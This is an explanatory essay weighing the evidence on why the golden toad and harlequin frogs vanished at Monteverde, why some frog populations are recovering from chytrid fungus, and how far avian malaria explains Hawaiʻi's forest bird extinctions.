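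Something must have killed the adult golden toads, because failed breeding can't explain such a sudden loss. Their pools dried up in 1987 and nearly all the eggs and tadpoles died, but that removed only one year's young. Sightings of adults fell by about 99% in a year, whereas far more than 1% of adults in this family of toads normally survive from one year to the next.

### The case for climate

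The most obvious possible cause was the weather. El Niño, a periodic natural warming of the Pacific off South America, had brought hot, dry conditions to much of Costa Rica in 1986–87. Pounds and Crump divided each year's rainfall record into four periods. Of the 20 years they compared, only 1986–87 was abnormally dry in all four.

The harlequin frogs also seemed to react to the drought. In an earlier dry spell, many females had hidden in damp crevices, so most of the frogs in the open were male. In March 1987, females outnumbered males for the first time on record. Pounds and Crump inferred that the crevices had dried out and the frogs had moved to the last wet places beside the stream. If so, the record count was due to crowding rather than a larger population.

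Pounds and Crump doubted that thirst alone had killed the frogs. Harlequin frogs also vanished from the wetter Caribbean side of the mountains, and red-eyed leaf frogs came out to breed after the rains returned, then disappeared. They suggested that the drought had combined with either a disease or pesticides concentrated in mist. Under their climate-linked epidemic hypothesis, heat and dryness weakened the frogs' defences, and a parasite spread easily because the frogs were crowded together. They thought parasites were unlikely to become so lethal without such a change, which is a reasonable assumption for parasites that had always lived in the forest but not for a newly introduced one.

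In 1999 Pounds and two colleagues linked the losses to global warming. They reported that dry-season days without mist had become more common at Monteverde, and proposed that clouds were forming higher up the mountains as the air warmed. In 2006 Pounds and a larger team extended the argument to harlequin frogs across Central and South America. They compared tropical air temperatures with the year each species was last seen, and found that species tended to disappear after warm years.

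This was puzzling, because Bd prefers cool conditions. The team proposed that warming had increased cloud cover, which made days cooler and nights warmer, keeping mountain habitats closer to the fungus's ideal temperature. Researchers call this the chytrid-thermal-optimum hypothesis. "Disease is the bullet killing frogs, but climate change is pulling the trigger," Pounds said at the time, according to State of the Planet's *El Niño and a Pathogen Killed Costa Rican Toad, Study Finds*.

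### The case for a spreading wave

The main alternative is the spreading-wave hypothesis, a version of the novel pathogen hypothesis in which Bd killed frogs as it reached them, regardless of the weather. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Evidence | If climate triggered a fungus already present | If a new fungus was spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Frogs collected before the declines | Some carry Bd | None carry Bd |
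| Timing of declines | Distant populations decline together, after unusual weather | Neighbouring populations decline one after another |
| Declines in normal weather | Rare | Common |

*Riding the Wave* (Lips, Diffendorfer and colleagues, 2008) tested the second prediction by mapping when frog populations had declined. The declines advanced from Monteverde towards Panama at about 21 kilometres a year, and distance explained almost all of the variation in their timing. In the Andes, three of four proposed waves were statistically significant, although distance explained less than half of the variation in each.

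Another reason the Andean waves are weaker evidence is that the researchers used declines as a stand-in for the fungus's arrival and chose the starting points and routes after looking at the records. The result for the fourth wave, from Venezuela, was not significant, but leaving out one species would have made it significant.

The timing of declines elsewhere in Central America provides a better test. Two related species at Las Tablas, near the Panamanian border, appeared to be thriving when Pounds and Crump wrote their paper. They suggested that local topography might have protected some mountains from the drought. But biologists then reported declines at Las Tablas and in western Panama between 1993 and 1997, according to *Spread of Amphibian Chytrid Fungus across Lowland Populations of Túngara Frogs*. The 1986–87 drought can't easily explain losses that came so much later, but they are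 what we would expect if a wave of chytrid was moving southeast.

Lips describes seeing one of these die-offs in *Witnessing extinction in real time*. She returned to a protected site in December 1996 and found dozens of dead and dying frogs. The habitat was intact and the weather was "perfect for frogs", but the animals turned out to have Bd. The fungus could therefore kill many frogs without a drought, though this doesn't prove it did so at Monteverde.

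### How strong was the link with temperature?

Lips and colleagues also criticised the 2006 study for using the dates when species were last seen, which can be long after their populations collapse. One Ecuadorian harlequin frog species declined in 1980, but somebody saw a single individual in 2002. Among species whose decline and last sighting had different dates, the average gap was 11 years, which is far too long to test whether frogs disappear the year after a warm year.

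To see how much this mattered, the researchers altered the dates at random in 10,000 simulations for each level of error. The original correlation between temperature and last sightings was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match. With typical errors of two years, only 1.4% of simulations produced a correlation that strong. The result therefore depends on precise dates, but the test probably exaggerates the problem, because the recorded dates already contained errors and adding more will weaken almost any correlation.

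Rohr, Raffel and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the Links Between Climate, Disease Spread, and Amphibian Declines*, found that the correlation between warming and frog disappearances was robust. They objected to the conclusion that warming had caused the disappearances, because other variables predicted them better, including regional banana and beer production. Temperatures, production and frog losses had all risen over the same decades, so they would be correlated whether or not one caused another. Their other results were mostly the opposite of what the chytrid-thermal-optimum hypothesis predicts.

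The banana comparison shows that a shared upward trend isn't enough to tell a cause from a coincidence, so temperature could still have contributed to the losses. The same problem affects the wave hypothesis, since a disease that reaches more places each year also produces a rising trend. Rohr and colleagues found a geographical pattern in the timing of the losses, but thought its cause was still uncertain.

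One solution is to remove the long-term trend and look for years with unusually high or low losses. Rohr and Raffel did this in *Linking Global Climate and Temperature Variability to Widespread Amphibian Declines* (2010). A trend consistent with epidemic spread accounted for 59% of the variation in harlequin frog losses over time, and El Niño accounted for 59% of what remained. They proposed that El Niño makes temperatures more variable, which weakens amphibians' defences against infection. This supports the view that climate influenced year-to-year losses in an epidemic that was already spreading.

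### Was the forest drying out?

Weather records at Monteverde covered only a few decades, so the climate scientists Kevin Anchukaitis and Michael Evans used trees to study earlier conditions. Tropical trees often lack clear annual rings, but the balance of two forms of oxygen in their wood changes between wet and dry seasons. Anchukaitis sampled nearly 30 old trees and found two with a usable record. He and Evans analysed thousands of slivers of wood to reconstruct about a century of moisture levels.

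In *Tropical cloud forest climate variability* (2010), Anchukaitis and Evans reported no drying trend associated with global warming. Most of the year-to-year variation came from El Niño. The dry season after the 1986–87 El Niño was the driest in the record, but they considered it within the range of natural variability. Anchukaitis told State of the Planet that El Niño had triggered the toad's extinction.

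Pounds disagreed, saying that his own measurements of rain and mist over 40 years did show drying, and that the trees could not record changes from day to day or week to week. This is a fair objection, because a cloud forest can get the same total moisture in two years but have much longer dry spells in one of them. *Experimental evidence of climate change extinction risk in Neotropical montane epiphytes*, a 2024 study of plants that grow on trees, also describes warmer nights and longer, more frequent droughts at Monteverde.

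The two sides were partly measuring different things. The tree record is evidence against a large, steady loss of moisture before 1987, but not against more frequent short dry spells. Even if Pounds is right about the trend, warming may not have caused the exceptional drought of 1986–87, and the toads might not have survived a slightly milder one.

### When did the fungus arrive?

The wave hypothesis would be wrong if Bd had reached Monteverde only after the frogs disappeared. For years nobody could rule this out, because the earliest confirmed infection there dated from 2003. Cheng, Rovito and colleagues then tested museum specimens for the fungus's DNA (*Coincident mass extirpation of neotropical amphibians*, 2011). They traced Bd from southern Mexico in the early 1970s to western Guatemala in the 1980s and 1990s, and found it had reached Monteverde by 1987.

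Lips and colleagues had examined skin from 64 Monteverde frogs of 18 species, collected between 1979 and 1984, and found no Bd. But a sample that size could have missed the fungus even if as many as 5.6% of frogs were infected. The researchers also had to combine species that may differ greatly in how easily they catch it.

In a larger survey, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica*, De León, Zumbado-Ulate and colleagues (2019) tested 1,016 museum specimens from across the country. The earliest infected frog they found dated from 1964, more than 20 years before the Monteverde crash, but infection became about three times as common after the 1980s.

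So Bd was already in Costa Rica before 1987. It may still have been new to Monteverde, or a deadlier strain may have arrived in a country that already had a milder one. Or the same strain may have been present at low levels for decades until conditions changed, as the climate-linked hypothesis requires. The rise in infection is consistent with all three possibilities.

### How drought and disease could work together

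A drought can make an epidemic worse by crowding animals together. In March 1987, the visible density of harlequin frogs was 4.4 times what Pounds and Crump expected for the season. That April, Crump counted 133 golden toads in one pool about the size of a kitchen sink.

If transmission depends on density, crowding could have a very large effect. In the textbook model of a fatal disease, a disease with a normal R0 of 1.2 would kill about 31% of the frogs. If crowding made contacts 4.4 times as frequent throughout the outbreak, R0 would rise to about 5.3 and the disease would kill 99.5%, close to the 99% fall in sightings. But a disease with a normal R0 of 5 would kill almost as many frogs without a drought, so we can't tell from the severity of the crash whether the drought was necessary.

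Dry weather can also hinder Bd, whose spores need moisture. The effect would depend on whether the frogs' last refuges stayed wet enough for the fungus, as the splash zones beside streams probably did. *Disease, Drought, and Warming*, a 2026 study of a declining mountain amphibian, cites evidence from other species that drought may help amphibian diseases spread.

Long-term warming can bring frogs and fungus together in other ways. Retreating glaciers left new ponds in the Peruvian Andes, and three frog species colonised them. Bd followed and the frogs began to die. Lips and colleagues call this a straightforward example of how climate change might cause extinctions, though they reject warming as the driver of the wider epidemic.

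### Harlequin frogs since the declines

The Monteverde dispute came to include harlequin frogs because the whole genus was collapsing. In 2005 La Marca and colleagues reviewed 113 species but could judge the population trend of only 52, of which 42 had lost at least half their numbers. When Lips and colleagues reanalysed the data by altitude, they found that every species living above 1,000 metres had declined, compared with 30% of those near sea level. This contradicted the 2006 climate study, which had reported the greatest losses at middle altitudes.

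Jaynes and colleagues reported in 2022 that as many as 32 of more than 80 missing harlequin frog species had been found again. One of the best known is the Jambato toad of Ecuador, which disappeared in the late 1980s until biologists found it again in 2016. It had once been very common. *Path for recovery*, a study of its last known locality, cites a 1981 count of up to 50 toads per square metre.

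A rediscovery usually means that a few animals survived, not that the population has recovered. Lötters and colleagues reviewed the genus in 2023, when biologists recognised 131 species, and found that none had improved in population status since 2004. They named habitat change, disease and climate change as continuing threats.

Holdridge's toad, a relative of the golden toad, vanished from another Costa Rican mountain at about the same time. The IUCN declared it extinct in 2008, but a biologist found it again two years later. That is a reason for some caution about the golden toad, but the golden toad is unlikely to reappear, because it had a tiny range and biologists have searched that range for decades.

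### What evidence would settle the question?

The most direct evidence that Bd wiped out the golden toad would be a specimen that died in 1987 or 1988 with a severe skin infection. Nobody has reported one. Richards-Hrdlicka tested three preserved golden toads in 2013 and found no Bd, but collectors had probably caught them before the fungus reached Monteverde. Even an infected toad would not show whether the species could have survived the disease in a wetter year.

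A more realistic test would identify the strain of Bd in specimens of other Monteverde frogs collected before and during the crash, much as Boyette and colleagues did for the Brazilian frogs. If Bd-GPL, the global strain, first appeared in about 1987, its arrival would be enough to explain the timing. If it had already infected Monteverde's frogs for 20 years without killing many of them, something else must have changed in 1987, and the drought would be the leading candidate.

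## Why are some frog populations recovering?

In the best-studied cases, frog populations are recovering from chytridiomycosis mainly because the surviving frogs have better defences against it. Bd is still present at these sites and seems as deadly as ever to frogs without such defences. But in the 2019 global count, only about a fifth of the surviving species with a known trend showed even early signs of recovery.

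### What each explanation predicts

An epidemic can subside because the pathogen, the host or the conditions in which they meet have changed. Each possibility leads to a different prediction about frogs.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The fungus weakened | Recent samples of Bd kill fewer frogs than older samples do under the same conditions |
| Frogs became resistant | Frogs from recovering populations have lighter infections than unexposed frogs, even in a laboratory or a new lake |
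| Frogs became tolerant | They have infections just as heavy, but fewer of them die |
| Survivors live where Bd does badly | Frogs survive at warm or salty sites but die in cool fresh water |
| New recruits outpace deaths | Infected adults still die early, but enough young frogs replace them |

To distinguish resistance from tolerance, biologists swab a frog's skin and measure the amount of Bd DNA (the infection load). Several of these explanations can be true of one population. A frog may also become more resistant after an earlier infection because its immune system responds better, but it would not pass that protection on to its young.

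### Did the fungus weaken?

Biologists had good reason to suspect that the fungus had weakened. A less deadly strain gives its host more time to infect others, and Bd can weaken in a laboratory. Langhammer, Lips and colleagues (2013), in *A Fungal Pathogen of Amphibians, Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis, Attenuates in Pathogenicity*, compared two samples of the same isolate. The sample grown on artificial media for more than six years had become less dangerous than the one recently thawed.

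The main test in wild populations comes from Panama, where Bd caused outbreaks at El Copé in 2004, El Valle in 2006 and Altos de Campana in 2007. For *Shifts in disease dynamics in a tropical amphibian assemblage* (2018), Voyles, Woodhams and colleagues returned to all three sites and looked for 12 streamside species that had crashed or vanished. Nine were recovering, including *Atelopus varius*, the harlequin frog that had disappeared from Monteverde.

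The researchers compared frozen samples of Bd from 2004 with samples from 2012–13. The old and new samples grew at similar rates, produced similar numbers of zoospores and were equally good at suppressing amphibian immune cells. The team also exposed harlequin frogs to three old and three new isolates. Every exposed frog caught the fungus and died within 48 days. An experiment that kills every animal could miss a small change in virulence, but the old and new isolates also showed no significant difference in how quickly they killed the frogs. The fungus had not become mild enough to explain the recoveries.

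Voyles and colleagues had less direct evidence about the frogs, because they had no living frogs from before the outbreak to expose to Bd. They compared skin secretions, which contain chemicals that slow the fungus. In some species, secretions collected after the outbreak slowed the fungus more than those collected before it. Secretions from wild harlequin frogs also slowed it more than those from a captive colony whose founders had left the forest before Bd arrived. These results fit the idea that the wild frogs became more resistant, but some of the samples came from different places, and captivity could itself weaken a frog's defences.

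Frogs might also have moved up from the lowlands and replaced those that died. That is unlikely for at least three of the recovering species, which live only in the mountains.

### Young toads with immature defences

Midwife toads in the Pyrenees show how much a population's fate can depend on its young. All the populations in one western area crashed after Bd arrived, and four still survived 19 years later. *Early maturation of host antimicrobial peptide defences is associated with host–pathogen coexistence* (Jervis, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of these four at the time of year when tadpoles turn into toads. At Lac d'Arlet, 17 of the 26 young toads found were dead, compared with 10 of 130 at the other three lakes.

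The researchers analysed antimicrobial peptides, small protein-like molecules in the toads' skin secretions. Four of the eight known peptides they tested slowed the growth of Bd in culture. Young toads at Lac d'Arlet were more likely than those elsewhere to have a simple, tadpole-like mixture with less of the protective peptides. These toads had apparently changed from tadpoles, and grown the skin that Bd infects, before their chemical defences had developed.

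The team could sample only nine live young toads at Lac d'Arlet, and the result doesn't show that the peptides caused the difference in deaths. *Amphibian chytridiomycosis outbreak dynamics* reports that skin bacteria also differ between the populations with continuing outbreaks and the stable ones, while the Bd infecting them shows no marked genetic differences. It is also unclear whether the stable populations evolved better defences. Jervis and colleagues suspect that tadpoles that spend a winter in the lake have more time and food to develop their defences.

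### The yellow-legged frogs of Yosemite

The Sierra Nevada yellow-legged frog provides the best evidence that resistance can restore a population. It was once the most common amphibian in the high mountains of eastern California, but it has disappeared from more than 90% of its range. The decline began in the late 1800s, when people stocked naturally fishless lakes with trout. Bd arrived in the mid-1900s and destroyed many of the remaining populations.

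In *Large-scale recovery of an endangered amphibian* (2016), Knapp, Fellers and colleagues analysed more than 7,000 surveys from Yosemite National Park over 20 years and found that the frogs had become seven times as abundant, increasing by about 11% a year. Part of the increase came from the end of fish stocking, after which trout died out in many lakes. But the loss of trout can't explain why frogs from Yosemite were less susceptible to chytridiomycosis in laboratory trials than frogs from places that Bd had not reached, a result reported in SF State's *Biologists find first evidence frogs can recover from deadly fungus*.

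Knapp, Wilber and colleagues (2024), in *Reintroduction of resistant frogs facilitates landscape-scale recovery*, then tested whether the frogs would stay resistant after being moved. Between 2006 and 2020, they took adults from three recovering populations to 12 sites in Yosemite that had no frogs, in 24 transfers of 18 to 99 frogs each.

In the three source populations, 69–96% of frogs had Bd, but the typical load was at most one-hundredth of the level at which frogs die. The loads changed little after the team moved frogs to new lakes, although they should have risen if the old lakes had been protecting the frogs. Frogs bred at nine of the 12 sites, and their young grew into adults there. At the three sites with long enough records, these new adults survived at least as well as the relocated frogs, which suggests that the resistance is inherited.

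The study had no comparison group of unexposed frogs released at the same lakes, but earlier attempts to move unexposed frogs to sites with Bd had consistently failed because the frogs developed heavy infections and died.

The team modelled each new population for 50 years, starting with 40 adults, to estimate how long it would last. Six of the 12 had a less than even chance of extinction, provided that more than 10% of juveniles survived their first year. This is a modest standard for "likely to persist", since it allows a 40% risk of extinction. For the other six, extinction was always more likely than survival. At least three of the nine populations that bred must be in this second group.

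Frogs did better at the sites chosen later, because the team had learned to look for features such as submerged boulders where frogs can spend the winter. Five of the seven populations the team started after 2013 had first-year adult survival of at least 50%, compared with one of the five started earlier. At some sites, frogs have begun spreading into nearby lakes and streams.

### Living with a fungus that still kills

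A recovered population can still lose animals to Bd. Fleay's barred frog, which lives beside rainforest streams in eastern Australia, declined severely in the 1980s and then began to recover. Newell, Goldingay and Brooks (2013), in *Population Recovery following Decline in an Endangered Stream-Breeding Frog*, found that its numbers rose three- to tenfold at two streams over seven years.

Hollanders, Grogan and colleagues marked 686 of these frogs at three streams and followed them for four years (*Recovered frog populations coexist with endemic Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis despite load‐dependent mortality*, 2022). Frogs with an average infection load were no more likely to die than uninfected frogs. But the death rate was 4.4 times that of uninfected frogs at a load about 70 times the average, and 11 times at a load about 700 times the average.

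The populations remained stable because such heavy infections were rare. In any six-week period, an uninfected frog had about a 25% chance of catching Bd, while an infected frog had about a 93% chance of clearing it. Fleay's barred frogs also had lighter infections than three other species at the same streams, as expected if they are resistant. But one of those species, a close relative, is recovering too, even though its odds of infection were about eight times those of Fleay's barred frogs where the two live together. Its recovery may depend more on tolerance.

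The sample was 86% male and included no juveniles, so it could have missed deaths among younger frogs. A later study, *Limited impact of chytridiomycosis on juvenile frogs in a recovered species*, found no effect of Bd on the death rate of young Fleay's barred frogs, although the most vulnerable may have died before anyone could mark them. In Yosemite, by contrast, many yellow-legged frogs still die of the disease soon after they change from tadpoles.

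In Brazil, Boyette and colleagues swabbed 539 living frogs at Boracéia between 2022 and 2024. Infection was more evenly spread among species, whether or not they had declined, than in the museum specimens from the 1980s. The researchers think the frogs may have evolved tolerance, but infection rates alone can't show how much harm the fungus is doing.

### Warm refuges and faster replacement

Some frogs survived because of where they lived. In the early 1990s, Bd eliminated Australia's common mistfrog from high-altitude sites but not from lower ones. Sapsford, Voordouw and colleagues report in *Infection dynamics in frog populations with different histories of decline* that mistfrogs have since reappeared at many of the high sites. Frogs from the warmer lowlands may have recolonized them, but that doesn't by itself explain why mistfrogs now survive in the cooler places where they once died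 out.

Other populations may survive by replacing their dead more quickly. When disease kills many adults, the remaining frogs may breed more, or more of their young may survive because they have less competition. Valenzuela Sanchez (2022) calls this compensatory recruitment and describes it as a key reason some susceptible populations coexist with Bd, but says biologists know little about how it works.

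If 80% of adult frogs normally survive each year, a population of 100 adults needs 20 new adults a year to stay the same size. If disease cuts survival to 40%, it needs 60 new adults. A species that lays thousands of eggs may manage this if a few more tadpoles survive, but one that raises a handful of young probably can't. Late maturity makes the problem worse. At 40% survival, if the young take five years to mature, only about one of the original 100 adults will still be alive when this year's eggs mature.

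Midwife toads in Switzerland may be replacing the individuals they lose to the chytrid fungus Bd. The species is highly susceptible, but Tobler, Borgula and Schmidt (2012), in *Populations of a Susceptible Amphibian Species Can Grow*, found no negative effect of Bd on population growth between 2002 and 2008.

### Can people help frogs survive infection?

Bd dies at around 30 °C, so biologists have tried giving frogs somewhere to warm up. Anthony Waddle and colleagues stacked bricks with holes in them inside small greenhouses, and tested these "frog saunas" in Sydney on green and golden bell frogs. In one experiment, they took frogs that had cleared an infection in warm conditions and exposed them to Bd again in the cold. About 86% survived, compared with 22% of frogs that had never had the disease (Kimbrough, 2024, *Frog saunas may help threatened frogs fight off deadly fungus*).

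Science News' *Tiny saunas help frogs fight off chytrid fungus* described the recovered frogs as 23 times as likely to survive. That figure seems to be an odds ratio, because a survival rate of 86% is only about four times one of 22%. The protection is still large and could last after a frog leaves the shelter.

The team also tested the greenhouse shelters for 15 weeks in 12 outdoor enclosures, shading half of the shelters. Frogs with unshaded shelters were 3.1 °C warmer on average and had much lighter infections, but infected frogs survived about as well as healthy ones in both groups. Every enclosure had a shelter, so the experiment can't show how many frogs would have died without one.

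The same shelters could harm frogs in colder places. Holmes, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Refuge or Ecological Trap*, measured winter temperatures inside shelters in Sydney and in Werribee, near Melbourne. The shelters exceeded 25 °C for at least an hour on 82.5% of days in Sydney but only 13.1% in Werribee. On a typical day in Werribee, they reached about 21 °C, which is close to ideal for Bd in culture, so a frog that chose the warmest hiding place could end up with a worse infection. The researchers measured only temperatures, so nobody yet knows whether this would happen to frogs in the shelters.

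Heat may also harm the frogs themselves. *Chytridiomycosis infection and heat compromise sperm quality in a threatened frog* (2026) reports that both the disease and high temperatures reduce sperm quality in bell frogs. A treatment that saves adults but reduces breeding would help a population less than one would expect from survival rates alone.

Salt is another possible treatment. *Complex Organisms Must Deal with Complex Threats*, a review of amphibian conservation, describes a study in which water with more than two parts per thousand of salt significantly reduced infection loads. But when conservationists altered the temperature and salinity of bell frogs' breeding ponds, the frogs still had high loads over four years. The review found only a handful of attempts to reduce the disease in the wild.

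Researchers have also treated wild mountain yellow-legged frogs with antifungals during die-offs, hoping to keep infections light enough for populations to survive (*Effectiveness of antifungal treatments during chytridiomycosis epizootics*, 2022). Bd can remain in the habitat afterwards, so treated frogs would still need their own defence against it.

### Why many species may not recover

Most recoveries involve single populations and don't spread easily. Resistant frogs in Yosemite often can't reach empty lakes because mountains and trout-filled water block them. Fleay's barred frog is still missing from at least three of its former sites. At El Copé, only about 20% of the species that had declined were recovering.

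Evolution is also less likely to rescue a small population. Suppose one frog in 1,000 carries a protective gene. A population of 10,000 will have about ten such frogs, but a population of 200 has less than a one in five chance of having any. The ʻamakihi, a Hawaiian honeycreeper, was much more common than the birds that disappeared, and some of its populations have become tolerant of malaria.

Selective breeding could speed up evolution by mating the most resistant frogs in captivity, although it also requires some inherited resistance. Genetic engineering could in principle add a protective gene that a species lacks, once researchers know which genes are protective. Knapp and colleagues say researchers need to better understand how effective these methods would be.

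Captive colonies can keep a species alive during an outbreak, but they don't prepare it for Bd. The Panama Amphibian Rescue and Conservation Project collected healthy harlequin frogs before the outbreak and has released their descendants where the epidemic has passed. Roberto Ibáñez of the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute warned in *What stops mass extinctions?* (2018) that these frogs may have weaker defences than wild survivors. Nearly all the captive-bred Kihansi spray toads released in Tanzania died within months.

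## How much of Hawaiʻi's bird loss is due to avian malaria?

Avian malaria is probably the main cause of Hawaiʻi's forest bird extinctions since about 1900, but the islands had already lost many species by then. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Saving Kauaʻi Forest Birds*, 39 of the 56 native honeycreeper species are extinct, and 23 of those died out after mosquitoes arrived in the early 19th century. Mosquito-borne disease therefore caused at most 59% of these extinctions, and probably fewer, because rats, cats and forest clearance were also killing birds during that time.

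### How the disease reached the birds

The southern house mosquito, *Culex quinquefasciatus*, first arrived at Lahaina on Maui, presumably in 1826, and was widespread by the late 1800s, according to *Transcriptional response of individual Hawaiian Culex quinquefasciatus mosquitoes*. More introductions followed, and mosquitoes from the southwest Pacific eventually replaced the original American ones.

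The mosquitoes could not spread malaria until there were infected birds for them to bite. People imported foreign birds, some of which carried the parasite *Plasmodium relictum*. Neddermeyer and colleagues put the parasite's arrival at around 1900, but the date is uncertain. Biologists first found the parasite in the blood of native birds in the late 1930s, according to *Transcriptome assembly and differential gene expression of the invasive avian malaria parasite*, and confirmed that it was killing the birds only in the 1950s.

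The parasite multiplies in a bird's organs before it invades the red blood cells. Once a mosquito picks it up, it has to develop and spread beyond the gut before the insect can infect another bird. This takes much longer in cool weather. In *Variation in pathogen load and the pathogen load–infectiousness relationship*, Seidl, Parise and colleagues (2026) let 820 mosquitoes feed on canaries and kept them at four temperatures. At 28°C, the parasite had spread beyond the gut in an estimated 39% of the mosquitoes after eight days. At 20°C, it had done so in only 29% after 18 days, by which time many wild mosquitoes would be dead. The parasite stops developing at around 13°C, so the cool forests high on the mountains became a refuge for birds.

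Birds that survive the first illness usually stay infected at a low level. Seidl and colleagues estimated that birds of two native species infect roughly 9 to 14 times as many mosquitoes during this long chronic stage as during the short acute one. Introduced birds can also sustain the disease without any native birds present. House finches made up about 3% of the birds at the sites where they lived, but accounted for about 30% of estimated transmission there, apparently because mosquitoes bite them so often. The researchers detected the parasite at 63 of the 64 sites where they had tested enough birds, including many above 1,700 metres.

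The same mosquito also spreads avian pox, a virus that causes growths on a bird's bare skin, such as on its feet and around its eyes. Pox could have harmed native birds before malaria arrived.

### Losses before and after the mosquito

People were driving Hawaiian birds extinct long before mosquitoes arrived. *Modeling Future Conservation of Hawaiian Honeycreepers by Mosquito Management* reports that 71 bird species have been lost since people first settled the islands. Polynesian settlers cleared lowland forest, hunted large flightless birds and brought the Pacific rat. Biologists know many of the species lost in this period only from bones. After Europeans reached Hawaiʻi in 1778, ships brought cats, cattle, goats and other kinds of rat.

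| Period | Known losses | Could mosquito-borne disease be responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1826 | 16 honeycreepers, and many other birds | No, because there were no mosquitoes |
| 1826 to the late 1800s | Most lowland populations of several common honeycreepers | Possibly pox, or malaria if it arrived earlier than biologists think |
| Around 1900 | At least 12 land birds | Yes, but no one tested the birds |
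| Since the 1970s | Six more forest birds, and the wild ʻakikiki | Yes, often along with other threats |

Malaria alone does not easily explain the lowland losses of the 1800s. The ʻamakihi, ʻapapane and ʻiʻiwi, three honeycreepers that once lived from the coast to the mountains, were already extremely rare below 900 metres by the late 1800s, according to *Genetic structure along an elevational gradient in Hawaiian honeycreepers*. If malaria arrived only around 1900, something else must have begun the decline.

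Malaria is a more likely cause of the losses around 1900. McCallum and colleagues say that these 12 extinctions coincided with the first detection of malaria on the islands, and they consider disease the most plausible main cause, or at least an important one. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems if nobody found the parasite in native birds until more than 30 years later.

Biologists recorded the six more recently lost species in a major survey of Hawaiʻi's forests in the 1970s and 1980s and now consider them extinct. Elepaio (2025), the journal of the Hawaiʻi Audubon Society, lists them as the Kauaʻi ʻōʻō, ʻōʻū, kāmaʻo, olomaʻo, nukupuʻu and poʻouli. Only three of the six are honeycreepers, so the losses extend beyond that group.

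### What happens when a native bird catches malaria

In 1968 the biologist Richard Warner proposed that introduced diseases had wiped out native birds in the lowlands. He had taken birds from places without mosquitoes, including finches from Laysan, and caged them in the lowlands. Those that mosquitoes could reach fell ill with malaria or pox and died, while birds behind fine mesh stayed healthy. This was good evidence that the lowlands were deadly to native birds in the 1960s, but it could not show when they had become deadly.

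Charles van Riper and colleagues then looked for the same effect in wild birds by comparing surveys from different altitudes on Mauna Loa, a volcano on Hawaiʻi Island. They combined these surveys with laboratory experiments and concluded in 1986 that malaria limited the numbers and range of native honeycreepers. In the warm lowlands, mosquitoes bred all year and native birds were largely absent. Infections were heaviest at middle altitudes, where the birds and mosquitoes still overlapped.

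Later trials measured how often the infection kills. Neddermeyer and colleagues report the death rates after a single bite from an infectious mosquito:

| Species | Death rate |
|---|---|
| ʻIʻiwi | 90% |
| Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi | 65% |
| ʻApapane | 62.5% |

The ʻiʻiwi figure comes from a 1995 study by Carter Atkinson and colleagues. Trials on protected birds tend to be small, so the percentages are uncertain. A rate of 62.5% could mean five deaths among eight birds, for example, which would be compatible with a true death rate from about 24% to 91%. Captive birds also have plenty of food and no predators, so the same infection might kill more birds in the wild.

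### Could rats, cats or land clearing explain the losses instead?

Black rats and other introduced mammals spread through Hawaiʻi in the same century as the mosquito, so dates alone can't separate their effects. For some birds, rats are the more serious threat. The puaiohi, a thrush found only on Kauaʻi, nests in holes in canyon walls and trees, where rats can reach it. VanderWerf (2014) reported that malaria did not affect its survival, but that adult females died more often than males, probably because rats killed them on their nests. *Improved status of the conservation reliant Oahu Elepaio* (2023) reports that rats and avian pox are the two main threats to the Oʻahu ʻelepaio, another forest bird, which survives only because people control the rats.

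Honeycreeper populations can also collapse for reasons other than malaria. The palila lives high on the dry slopes of Mauna Kea, and its numbers fell by an estimated 89% between 1998 and 2021, according to *The continued decline of the Palila (Loxioides bailleui) on Mauna Kea* (2025). In Environment Hawaiʻi's *Decline in Palila Population Measured at 90 Percent Over Last Quarter Century*, the biologist Noah Hunt lists contributing factors including habitat loss, fire, climate, introduced plants, reduced seed production and feral cats.

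But these threats don't explain why, on most of the islands, the surviving honeycreepers live mainly in high, cool forest. Rats live in those forests too, so they don't explain why the birds survived there. Land clearing was worst in the lowlands and would also leave most survivors in the mountains, but honeycreepers disappeared even from lowland areas that seemed relatively undisturbed. Hunting is an even less likely explanation, although Hawaiians caught some species for their feathers. Mosquito-borne disease explains both the empty lowland forests and the survivors in the mountains.

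The number of extinctions due to malaria is harder to estimate. Smith and colleagues linked 16 Hawaiian bird extinctions at least partly to disease, about 23% of the 71 species lost since people arrived. Among honeycreepers, the upper limit is the 23 species lost since 1826, some of which may have died out before malaria arrived or because of other threats. Disease probably contributed to at least a dozen bird extinctions in Hawaiʻi, but no one knows how many of those species would have survived without it.

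### How the ʻakikiki disappeared from the wild

The ʻakikiki provides much better evidence, because biologists were studying individual birds as the population collapsed. Justin Hite, Lisa Crampton and Eben Paxton (2026) analysed monitoring data from 2015 to 2022 at Halepaʻakai, a site on Kauaʻi's high Alakaʻi plateau. They found that the number of breeding pairs fell and adult survival dropped sharply as malaria infections increased, Maui Now reports. Nesting success stayed fairly stable, but adults were dying too quickly for the young to replace them.

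Birds, Not Mosquitoes estimated the population at 454 in 2018, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *SPECIES PROFILE* put it at 45 in 2021. If both estimates are right, the population shrank by an average of 54% a year. In that case, average annual survival was at most 46%, and probably lower, since some of the birds alive in 2021 had hatched after 2018. Estimates for such a rare bird are rough, but this is far below the 88% annual adult survival that Woodworth, Nelson and colleagues (2001) reported in *Breeding Productivity and Survival of the Endangered Hawai'i Creeper* for a healthier population of a similar honeycreeper in a high-altitude refuge.

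In that population, about 32% of young birds were still alive and in the study area a year later. If the ʻakikiki had the same rate and adult survival were 88%, a pair would need to raise about 0.75 young a year to keep the population stable. If adult survival were 46%, the pair would need to raise about 3.4, and more if malaria was also killing young birds.

That would be difficult even for an exceptional ʻakikiki. A female that biologists named Pakele raised six young from three nests in one year, and no other ʻakikiki is known to have raised three broods in a year, according to the Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project's *Honoring Pakele, the last known wild ʻakikiki* (2026). She probably hatched in 2019, and biologists recorded 13 of her nesting attempts. Her longtime mate disappeared in 2023, and a younger mate disappeared later. She was last seen on 29 August 2025. The Fish and Wildlife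 Service had predicted that the wild population would die out between 2022 and 2025, most likely in 2023.

Rats are unlikely to have caused the collapse. A rat that kills a female on her nest normally ends the nesting attempt too, so nesting success should have fallen along with adult survival. The evidence that malaria caused it is still a correlation between rising infection and falling survival, but researchers have rarely had such detailed records of a population on its way to extinction.

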